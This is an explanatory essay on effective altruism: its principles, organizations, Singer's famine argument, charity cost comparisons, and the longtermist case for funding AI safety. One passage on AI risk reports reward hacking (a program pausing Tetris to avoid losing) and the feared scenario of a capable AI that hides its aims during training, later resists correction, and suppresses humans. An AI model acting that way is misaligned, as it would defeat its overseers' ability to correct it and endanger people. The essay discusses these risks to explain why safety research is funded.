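# Effective Altruism and AI Safety: Impartial Helping, Earning to Give, and Their Influence on Grants, Careers and Policy

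## What effective altruism is and how its organizations fit together

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the results. The name also refers to the loose movement of people who pursue this project. The movement grew out of several groups that formed in the United States, in Oxford and online in the 2000s, and has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries, according to its official introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*. Some of them pay for malaria nets, others campaign against cages for hens, and many now work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The work on AI has drawn the movement into national politics in the United States, where the Trump administration has attacked it for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from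 fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

### The definition and the principles

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found several of the movement's organizations, defines effective altruism as an intellectual project and a practical one. The first uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and the second uses the answers to improve the world. As a working assumption, MacAskill takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. He would drop this assumption if the movement became convinced that the best way to do good was to promote something else, such as art or biodiversity for its own sake.

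MacAskill uses "most" to mean making the money already set aside go further, not giving up more money. Someone who gives away 1 percent of her income and chooses the recipient with great care fits his definition better than someone who gives away half on impulse. He also counts theoretical models and argument as "evidence". Critics sometimes suppose that effective altruists trust only randomized trials, and he replies that no trial could yield the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. AI risk could hardly have become a cause for effective altruists without this broader view of evidence.

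He states equal counting as a formal condition on possible worlds that contain exactly the same individuals, finite in number. If one can pair each individual in world A with one in world B who has the same level of wellbeing, then A and B are equally good. For example, if Ana's wellbeing is 9 and Ben's is 5 in world A, and the reverse in world B, neither world is better, because it makes no difference who has which level. The condition does not require anyone to add wellbeing up, so an egalitarian who prefers 7 and 7 to 9 and 5 can accept it. It also does not apply to worlds with different numbers of people, such as one where humanity goes extinct and one where it survives. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, therefore depends on premises from outside the definition.

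MacAskill's definition also makes no claim about what people ought to do. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent wanted the definition to leave out any duty to make sacrifices, and 70 percent wanted it to make no moral claims at all. The wider membership seems to have felt differently. Of 1,843 people who answered a 2017 survey (a self-selected sample), 56.5 percent thought of effective altruism as a duty and 37.7 percent as an opportunity. MacAskill acknowledges that he was designing a concept as much as describing one. He wanted the definition to match what the movement did and to be useful to people with many moral views. He also notes that Giving What We Can, one of the organizations described below, had found that talking about opportunity brought in more pledges than talking about obligation.

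A definition like this is very hard to refute. When critics object that charity leaves the political causes of poverty in place, MacAskill can answer that effective altruists would favour political reform wherever it did more good, which makes the quarrel an "in-house dispute". This reply is logically fair, but it leaves the movement's actual habits (whom its members trust, which arguments they find plausible, where the money goes) out of the definition, and any effect on the world has come through those habits. *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, an essay from within the movement, gives critics more to dispute by adding to the project the claim that anyone who wants to contribute to the common good makes a mistake in not pursuing effective altruism.

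The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement and runs its main website, prefers a list of principles. There are four in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles*, which CEA calls provisional:

- Scope sensitivity: helping many matters more than helping a few, in proportion to the numbers.
- Impartiality: no extra weight for people because they are similar to the giver or close by in space or time.
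- Scout mindset: trying to find out what is true, where the temptation is to defend one's own ideas.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: money and time spent on one problem are not available for another.

CEA holds other ideas with less confidence. One is reasoning by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 for certain, because its expected value is 10 lives.

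A commenter on *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA*, a post on the movement's discussion forum, found the four principles vague and overlapping, and asked whether impartiality already included scope sensitivity. It doesn't quite, because someone could treat all strangers alike and still toss a coin between saving one and saving five, so that each had an equal chance. The commenter also doubted that "recognition of tradeoffs" prescribes any action, an objection that is harder to answer.

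The list of principles has also changed. An older Centre for Effective Altruism page, *What is effective altruism?*, began with commitment to others, meaning a willingness to take significant personal action, and MacAskill records integrity and a collaborative spirit among the principles of that period. The four current principles are all about how to think and choose. Honesty, integrity and compassion have moved to a later sentence in the official introduction.

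### Utilitarianism and ordinary charity

Many critics equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. MacAskill argues that they differ in three ways. Effective altruism doesn't require people to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, as utilitarianism does. Its principles also reject the reasoning that the ends justify the means, whereas utilitarianism sets no limits on the means. Finally, effective altruists may give priority to the worst off or value things besides wellbeing, while utilitarians consider only total wellbeing.

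Effective altruism and utilitarianism are different doctrines, but many effective altruists lean utilitarian. In the 2017 survey, 52.8 percent of respondents said they leaned towards utilitarianism, 12.6 percent towards some other view that judges acts by their outcomes, and only 3.9 percent towards deontology, the family of views built on duties and rights. MacAskill cautions that some may have misread the terms. In October 2026, The Economist complained in a leader, which the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, that effective altruists' calculations downplay duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. MacAskill's definition doesn't cancel those duties, but the survey gives the complaint some support as a guess about members' leanings.

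Donors usually start from a cause. Someone who lost a parent to a disease, or loved a school, looks for a well-run charity in that field. Effective altruists first ask which problem the money should go to. MacAskill calls this cause-neutrality, and he pairs it with neutrality about means, so research, lobbying and starting a company are all options as long as they violate no one's rights. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has remarked that effective altruists will even take lucrative for-profit work, which few people would call humanitarian, as a way to help.

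Effective altruism also changes how charities are judged. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told the news agency AFP, in The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, that older evaluations looked at overhead and executive pay, while GiveWell and its allies asked how much good an organization was doing. This research would hardly be worth doing if charities differed by only a few percent, but the official introduction to effective altruism claims that some help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

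### Where it came from

GiveWell is older than the name "effective altruism". Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 and, by GiveWell's account, started it with $300,000 from former coworkers. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. MacAskill and Ord drew on Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the rough number of hours in a working life.

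The two Oxford groups needed a legal umbrella with a name so they could hire staff. In December 2011, seventeen people voted on the name (on the 3rd according to MacAskill, on the 5th according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*). They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" from a shortlist that also included Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Philanthropy Association and Effective Utilitarian Community. The founders did not expect the public ever to see the name. Three months later, in *A Name for a Movement?*, Jeff Kaufman still leaned towards "Smart Giving" for the movement, but by February 2013 he noted that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

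The concern with AI came largely from elsewhere. The rationalists are an online community, devoted to reasoning better, that gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), by a critic with many friends among the rationalists, dates their beginnings to the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006–07. They later built the discussion site LessWrong and had close ties to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Oxford's own meeting point was the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. It studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

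In January 2003 a contributor who signed himself Anand wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human intelligence. He argued that a gift to an AIDS foundation was commendable, but that work on the Singularity, the expected arrival of such intelligence, would do more lasting good. It is unclear whether the Oxford voters had ever seen the phrase. Still, some people had ranked AI above disease in the name of effective altruism before any of the movement's organizations existed, so Oxford does not deserve sole credit for the idea. Rao calls rationalists and effective altruists together "the EA formation". The overlap in people and ideas partly justifies the label, but it makes it harder to see which group contributed what.

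### The organizations

Effective altruism has no leader, spokesperson or formal membership. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* (2025) explains that organizations have no official way to affiliate and that CEA keeps no register of those inspired by effective altruist ideas. The movement does have a handful of organizations that share founders, funders and staff.

| Organization | What it does | How it connects |
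|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Researches charities, chiefly in global health, and recommends the most cost-effective | Incubated the grantmaker that is now Coefficient Giving |
| Giving What We Can | Promotes the 10% Pledge, a public promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income | One of the two groups that created CEA |
| 80,000 Hours | Advises people on careers that do the most good | The other group that created CEA |
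| Centre for Effective Altruism | Runs conferences, the online forum and the main website; supports local groups; makes grants through EA Funds | Acts as steward of the community without directing it |
| Coefficient Giving | Makes grants in many fields, from malaria to AI safety; called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | The largest EA-linked grantmaker |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors and makes grants, with a focus on catastrophic risks | Formerly shared a legal parent with CEA |
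| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organizes grant recommendations, many of them in AI safety | Draws mainly on the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |

Most of the movement's money comes through Coefficient Giving, which funds both children's medicine and research on AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Good Ventures and GiveWell formed a partnership, named it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and made it independent in 2017. Causeartist's *Coefficient Giving* puts the organization's grants since 2014 at over $5 billion, including more than $1 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving still funds grants that GiveWell recommends, and has raised its near-term commitment to them to $1 billion.

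Staff also move between these organizations. Zach Robinson, who became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2024, had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. CEA grew from 42 to 66 people in 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*. Its legal parent at that point was still Effective Ventures, which had also housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Longview.

### The causes, and the place of AI among them

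Effective altruists have three main causes: global poverty, farmed animals, and global catastrophic risk, which covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. In the 2017 survey, 41 percent of respondents named extreme poverty as a top priority and 16 percent named AI. Attention has since shifted more than spending. Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*). According to CEA, global health received more than 60 percent of EA-linked grant dollars from 2012 to 2023. Olvera (2026), a longtime member, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many of her colleagues, including some in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

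AI safety is research and practice meant to keep AI systems, here chiefly very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of data and then adjust them by feedback, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may pursue something other than what its developers meant. Some researchers work on getting systems to pursue what people intend, which is called the alignment problem. Others study a system's internal workings or test it for dangerous abilities before release. AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. For example, designing a test that shows whether a model can help to make a weapon is safety work, while deciding who must run the test, who sees the result and whether a bad result stops the release is governance.

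CEA says in its press kit that EA funding and organizing helped establish or support the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and the testing organization METR. It also says that researchers inspired by effective altruism were "instrumental" in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The funding claim is fairly easy to check, since a grant has a sum, a date and a recipient. The claim about the training method is much harder to check. It requires evidence that particular researchers took up the problem because of the movement's arguments or money, and that OpenAI, which did early work on the method, would not have developed it anyway, out of rationalist worries or a commercial interest in models that follow instructions. Judging the movement's influence therefore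 means estimating what effective altruists call counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened.

Few of these sources are disinterested. CEA wrote its press kit to show what the movement had achieved, and Robinson, speaking amid the political attacks, had reason to stress malaria over AI. Officials who oppose AI regulation benefit if the network looks vast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, though AFP describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. The movement has no membership list, and a marriage or attendance at a conference shows little more than that people know each other. Grant records, statements people made at the time about why they took a job, and bill clauses that can be traced to a first draft are better evidence.

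## Impartiality toward people far away

Much of effective altruism's case for sending money abroad goes back to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972). By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, while its share of the unrecoverable cost of developing the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. Singer argued that people in rich countries could not justify this response, and that it was wrong for them to spend money on new clothes they did not need when it could have gone to famine relief.

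### Singer's argument

The argument has two moral premises and a factual one:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death at a much smaller sacrifice.

It follows that they have a duty to give, though most people see giving as generosity. For Singer, a sacrifice is comparable if it means causing something else equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote an equally important good.

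This is the strong version. In the moderate version, people must prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because the child's death would be very bad and muddy clothes are morally insignificant. The two versions differ when the sacrifice is morally significant but matters less than a life. Suppose a woman could save a stranger by giving up her yearly visit to her elderly parents. The strong version requires her to give it up, but the moderate version does not if the visit is morally significant.

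Singer believes the strong version, but offered the moderate one to show that even a principle few people would deny requires a great change in how they live. The philosopher John Arthur objected that someone could regard dressing well as morally significant without being obviously irrational, and would then owe very little. In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid. He still thought it would bind most people, since most would admit to spending considerable sums on things they consider morally insignificant.

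Singer's second premise compares only the harm prevented with the sacrifice made, and neither changes if the victim is ten thousand miles away instead of ten yards. He adds that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality cannot count a person for less merely because that person is far away. He does accept that distance can matter in practice. A helper may know better what a neighbour needs and be surer that the help arrives, which would be a good reason to start close to home. But he thought that by 1971 fast transport, instant communication and expert relief workers had nearly removed this advantage. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) again conceded that people may be more certain of helping those nearby, and said that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such, although the philosopher Frances Kamm had by then argued that nearness can matter in itself.

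For Singer, the number of other people who could help doesn't reduce a person's obligation either. He considers a donor who reasons that if everyone in her position gave £5 there would be enough, so she owes only £5. Her conclusion would follow if everyone else were going to give £5. They aren't, so giving more will prevent suffering that would otherwise happen.

The weak point in Singer's argument is the step from the drowning child to a general principle. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should save a child drowning in a pond, but they may agree for narrower reasons: the child is right there, nobody else is around, and such emergencies are rare. Singer argues against giving weight to the first two reasons. The cases do differ in rarity, since a passer-by may meet one drowning child in a lifetime, while a donor can save another stranger each time she has a few thousand dollars to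 spare. Singer accepts that the duty to help therefore continues for as long as the suffering does.

### Impartiality, cause-neutrality and sacrifice

Readers of Singer often conflate ideas that a person can hold separately. Geographic impartiality is the view that people's interests count equally wherever they live, so a child's life in Malawi matters as much as a child's life in Ohio. Cause-neutrality is about which problem to spend money on. Someone could be impartial between countries and still fund only cancer research because cancer killed her father. Neither idea determines how much to give.

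Under Singer's strong principle, people must give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them about as poor as a Bengali refugee. Effective altruists mostly ask for far less. By MacAskill's count, over 3,500 people had pledged to give 10% of their income by 2019. Showing that Singer demands too much therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to spend that 10% at home.

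### What it changes in practice

How much impartiality matters in practice depends on how much more a donation achieves abroad than at home. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life, for money it directed in 2022–2024, between $3,500 and $5,500 depending on the program. Insecticide-treated nets are at the top of that range and cost about $6 each, so the estimate implies very roughly 900 nets for each death averted. The number is high partly because most children who receive a net would have survived without it and some nets go unused, which fundraisers omit when they advertise saving a life for the price of a net.

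Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, offers a domestic comparison. NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* summarizes research finding that state expansions of eligibility saved about 27,400 lives, at a direct budgetary cost of about $5.4 million each. Britain measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each meaning one year in full health or its equivalent. NICE, the body that judges whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS), now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each such year. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports University of York estimates that extra spending on existing NHS care provides one for £5,000 to £15,000.

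| Program | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements, several poor countries | $3,500 | One life saved |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | One life saved |
| Cash incentives for vaccination, northern Nigeria | $4,500 | One life saved |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | One life saved |
| Medicaid expansion, United States | $5.4 million | One life saved, plus other benefits |
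| Existing NHS care | £5,000–£15,000 | One year in full health |
| New NHS medicines | £25,000–£35,000 | One year in full health |

On these figures, the budget that saves one life through Medicaid would save about 980 to 1,540 lives through GiveWell's programs. This comparison overstates the difference, because Medicaid also treats illnesses that would not have killed anyone and protects families from medical bills. The Medicaid estimate is also uncertain. The researchers found that expansion cut deaths among low-income adults by 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.4 percent. If the reduction were 4.4 percent, saving a life through Medicaid would cost about $3 million, still more than 500 times the cost through nets.

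The NHS comparison gives a smaller gap. If a child saved by a net lives another 50 healthy years, each of those years costs $110. At $1.30 to the pound, a healthy year costs about 60 times as much through the cheapest existing NHS care, and up to about 400 times as much through new medicines. Health economists usually give later years less weight, which would narrow the gap further. So "a thousand times further" fairly describes one comparison but shouldn't be used as a general rule.

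GiveWell once compared its malaria work with two of the most promising American charities it had investigated. Nurse-Family Partnership, which works with families in early childhood, cost $15,000 per child served, and the KIPP schools cost $9,000 to $20,000 per student a year. Spent on the current programs abroad, $15,000 would save roughly three or four lives. Better schooling and less crime are real benefits, but a donor who counts both groups of children equally would have to value those benefits very highly to prefer Nurse-Family Partnership.

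All of this rests on GiveWell's estimates, which GiveWell warns readers not to take literally (2017, updated 2025). Data on how common a disease is can be poor, a program may work less well than it did in the study, and the estimates depend on a judgment about how much extra income is worth as much as averting a death. In 2011 GiveWell found that errors had thrown one widely used published estimate off by a factor of about 100. If GiveWell's own figures were too optimistic by a factor of ten, its programs would still beat Medicaid by a factor of about 100 on lives saved, but the cheapest NHS care by a factor of only about six.

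GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. It supported programs in 32 countries, none of them rich, and expects to save about 86,000 lives. The $427 million included $53 million in urgent grants to fill gaps left by cuts in government aid.

### The suit, the Picasso and one's own child

In 2006 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah used Singer's pond example to challenge Singer's reasoning. A man in an expensive suit sees the drowning child. If distance doesn't matter, perhaps he should walk on, sell the suit and give the proceeds to save several children elsewhere. Appiah thought the man should clearly save the child, even though doing so would ruin the suit.

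At GiveWell's prices, selling an ordinary suit would not raise enough to save a life, so most passers-by face no conflict. But a man who ruins a $22,000 suit gives up the chance to save about four lives by selling it and donating the money. That sacrifice is of comparable moral importance, so Singer's strong principle does not require him to wade in. The principle therefore conflicts with the intuition that he should save the drowning child, even though the pond example was supposed to make the principle obvious.

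At a London debate in 2015, MacAskill considered a harder case, in which a rescuer can save either a child or a Picasso from a burning building. He argued that one could do good by saving the painting, selling it and buying malaria nets, according to the BBC's *What’s the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?*. If the rescuer may keep the painting and it sells for $5.5 million, the nets would save about a thousand people. The comparison of outcomes is hard to fault, but it is less clear that a decent person would leave the child, or that anyone should want rescuers to make such calculations during a fire.

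MacAskill's later work allows for that doubt. In an encyclopedia entry on effective altruism, MacAskill and Theron Pummer define it as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints", that is, moral limits on what one may do even for a good result. Philosophers usually have in mind bans on killing, stealing or breaking promises, and the man who carries out the painting fails to help the child but does none of these. The clause rules out saving the Picasso only if there is also a strict duty to rescue a person within reach, and the definition leaves open whether there is.

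Impartiality is hardest to accept when it involves one's own child, because few people regard favoring their child as a weakness. Singer grants that things normally go better if people look after their own lives first and other people's second. But he treats this as a useful rule for organizing society, given how limited altruism is, and thinks that mass starvation overrides it. The sacrifice he calls for explicitly includes dependents. MacAskill's definition avoids this conflict because it covers only the resources a person has decided to devote to doing good. Under his definition, a parent can pay for piano lessons without having to justify them, and then be strictly impartial with the money set aside for others. Most parents could accept this view, but it gives up Singer's claim that the piano lessons themselves need justification.

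### Projects, communities and care

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued against utilitarianism in 1973 that a person cannot treat her deepest projects as just one more input to the general good without giving up what makes her life worth living. John Gray has made a similar charge against effective altruists. The objection has real force against Singer's strong principle, and Singer's answer, that ordinary standards are at fault, will persuade only people who already trust the principle more than their attachments. It has much less force against geographic impartiality. Williams gives people a reason to keep some of their time and money for themselves, but once a donor has decided what to give away, her commitment to her novel or her marriage is no reason to send it to Leeds rather than Lagos.

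William Schambra, a critic from American philanthropy, defends local giving more directly. He argues that benevolence is stronger and more common when it grows out of reciprocity and face-to-face contact, and that community giving sustains civil society and, through it, democracy. His argument is partly a prediction that people will give less if they must give impartially, and the BBC's account of the debate includes a similar worry about charity that feels like "homework". The same account also includes weak evidence on the other side. In a show of hands, at least half the audience, by the chair's estimate, said MacAskill had changed how they would approach giving, but these were people who had paid up to £30 to hear him.

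The claim about democracy is harder to dismiss, because cost-per-life figures don't account for it. But local giving also has a drawback that Schambra leaves out. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), points out that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty. If everyone gave locally, rich towns would have well-funded charities and the people in greatest need would get almost nothing.

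Others object to impartiality on the basis of care ethics, which holds that morality starts with relationships between particular people and attention to their particular needs. Pettigrew replies that impartiality need not be cold. He observes that many effective altruists feel more dismay at the suffering of strangers than most people do, and he sees no obvious conflict with much of care ethics. This answers the charge of detachment, but a care ethicist can still reasonably insist that a daughter owes her mother more than she owes a stranger.

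The editors of a critical volume, *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, make a more practical complaint. Writing on OUPblog, they accuse effective altruists of bringing top-down answers to complicated local problems and of funding grassroots groups only if they can prove themselves on the movement's own terms. Even a strict impartialist should take this seriously, since Singer allowed that distance can make helpers worse judges of what people need. GiveWell partly responded in 2020 by changing the weights it places on income and on averting deaths to reflect a survey of people similar to those its programs reach, though recipients still did not choose the programs.

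### AI and people in poor countries

Applied to AI, geographic impartiality means that a job lost in Manila or a cure that reaches Malawi counts as much as the same loss or cure in California. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, invited proposals on this theme in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. It expected to award $10–30 million for work on how very capable AI might change health and incomes, with particular attention to the global poor. It kept the program separate from its fund for catastrophic AI risks and excluded projects that only use AI as a tool in clinics or schools.

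Coefficient Giving described several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years. The main obstacles would then be clinical trials, regulators and distribution, all of which take years to build up in poor countries. AI might also create enough wealth to end global poverty without anyone arranging for the poor to receive it. Or it might automate the call centres and outsourced software work that some countries had counted on to escape poverty, and reduce the tax revenue that pays for their health systems. Suggested projects ranged from a quarterly tracker of jobs and incomes in exposed industries to a team inside a government that would redesign cash transfers for a disrupted labour market. Coefficient Giving held that the core questions of global health work would still be who is helped, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. It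 also encouraged applicants with research proposals to explain how their work would lead to direct impact.

Some critics say that AI safety money and jobs cluster in a few rich places. The Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and METR, which CEA often cites as examples, all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, though three organizations are too few to establish a pattern. Coefficient Giving calls work focused on low- and middle-income countries relatively neglected, and says that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth has not been focused on the possibility of transformative AI. Its new program is small, worth between 1 and 3 percent of the more than $1 billion it granted in 2025. Determining where AI safety grants go would require a breakdown by country.

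People can help others who live far from where they work. A researcher in Berkeley who helped to prevent a catastrophe would protect people in Lagos too, just as a charity analyst in California can help to save children in Malawi. Geographic concentration becomes a failure of impartiality if it leads funders to overlook harms they would have noticed from elsewhere, such as the collapse of an outsourcing industry that a poor country's tax base depends on. Coefficient Giving opened its program to applicants anywhere and welcomed those who lived in poorer countries or knew them well. It set a deadline of August 21, 2026, according to Arizona State University's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a notice to the university's researchers.

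## Impartiality toward future people and the case for working on AI risk

If a death matters as much ten thousand miles away as next door, perhaps it also matters as much two hundred years from now. Suppose a factory owner saves money by burying drums of poison, which later leak and kill twenty villagers. His act seems just as wrong if the leak takes two hundred years as if it takes two. Anyone who agrees rejects pure time preference, the economists' term for valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would outweigh about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, and that 38 percent of the economists in a survey of specialists did too. They concede that their argument would fail at even a modest positive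 rate.

Rejecting time preference doesn't by itself imply that human extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. The poison from the leaking drums will harm people who are living in the village at the time, but extinction leaves nobody behind to harm. Counting it as a further loss requires the premise that it is bad if people who would have had good lives never exist. Singer's argument about famine does not contain this premise, since the refugees from East Bengal already existed, and neither does MacAskill's definition of effective altruism. The step to future people also depends on the factual premises that there will probably be very many of them and that people today can predictably affect how they fare. It also requires a rule for acting under uncertainty, because a donor can rarely know whether her money will prevent a catastrophe.

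Longtermists accept enough of these premises to treat improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, and strong longtermists treat it as the top one. In Greaves and MacAskill's version, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future (everything after about a century) and does much more good then than in the near future. They defend this claim only for the most important decisions, such as how to spend a charitable budget or which career to choose. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, stress that the standard arguments do not establish the broader view that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every decision.

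### How the argument developed

In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including speeding up technology. He supposed that the local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that each could sustain ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

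Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out the reasoning in steps. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some actions open to people today would shape the path of civilization to a degree that is not ridiculously small. What matters most is therefore to do what is best for that path. Beckstead relied on four philosophical assumptions:

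- Period independence: how well history goes depends on how well each period goes, so a good past does not make a good future less valuable.
- Additionality: more good things in a period, including more good lives, make that period better.
- Temporal impartiality: a period's value does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Only temporal impartiality resembles Singer's point about distance. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the same project, Beckstead wrote that other priorities, such as health in the developing world, become more pressing if one significantly relaxes the ethical conditions. He knew those priorities well. According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013), he had been research director of Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and sat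 on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from particular dangers over the next hundred years. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites his estimates of about 0.1 percent from nuclear war, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 10 percent from AI. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. He put the risk from all sources at one in six. He also gave reasons for preventing extinction that do not depend on counting future lives, such as what the present generation owes to the people who built civilization.

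Greaves and MacAskill tried to make the argument without relying on utilitarianism. They argue that when the stakes are very high, and the best option requires only a modest sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint, one ought to choose an option close to the best, whatever moral theory one holds. They note its similarity to the moderate version of Singer's principle. Some critics, including those who group longtermism with several futurist movements under the acronym TESCREAL, fear that such enormous stakes could be used to excuse harming people now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that constraints against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always a harmless way to achieve the same good.

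### Why AI carries so much of the argument

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, could permanently set the course of history. In one, a system that has improved itself pursues aims nobody intended and eliminates or suppresses humans because they might interfere. In the other, an authoritarian ruler uses such a system to dominate the world, then passes control to an AI successor that keeps his ideology in force. Either outcome could last as long as civilization does, because software can copy itself and does not age. This permanence matters because the effects of most actions presumably fade, or become impossible to predict, within a few generations.

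Shulman and Thornley argue that AI systems develop unintended aims partly because it is very hard to write human intentions into the reward function, the rule that scores a system's outputs in training. One program paused Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went as far right as it could. Its developers could correct a program like that, but the fear is that a much more capable system would behave well in training, hide its aims, and later resist correction.

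To compare this danger with others, Greaves and MacAskill estimated the number of future people. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, mostly because of the chance that humanity settles space or that conscious digital minds exist. They also tried 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. For AI, they assumed that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage point. The table gives the value of $100 in each field, in lives saved or their equivalent.

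| What $100 pays for | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If at least 10¹⁸ people will live in the future, every option aimed at the far future is more cost-effective than distributing bed nets, but if only 10¹⁴ will, AI safety work is the only one that is. For a reader who doubts that humans will settle other galaxies, the case for prioritizing the far future therefore rests on the AI estimate, which has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids to estimate the risk of an impact, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI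 safety work.

### When the case needs future people

The case for AI safety depends heavily on how much the money reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that saves 800,000 expected lives at $1,250 each, less than a quarter of the $5,500 GiveWell estimates for malaria nets. Even someone who gives future people no weight should then prefer AI safety. If the same money cuts the risk by only 0.0001 point, each expected life saved costs $125,000, and that person should prefer nets.

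| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved, living people only | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage point (invented) | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 point (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
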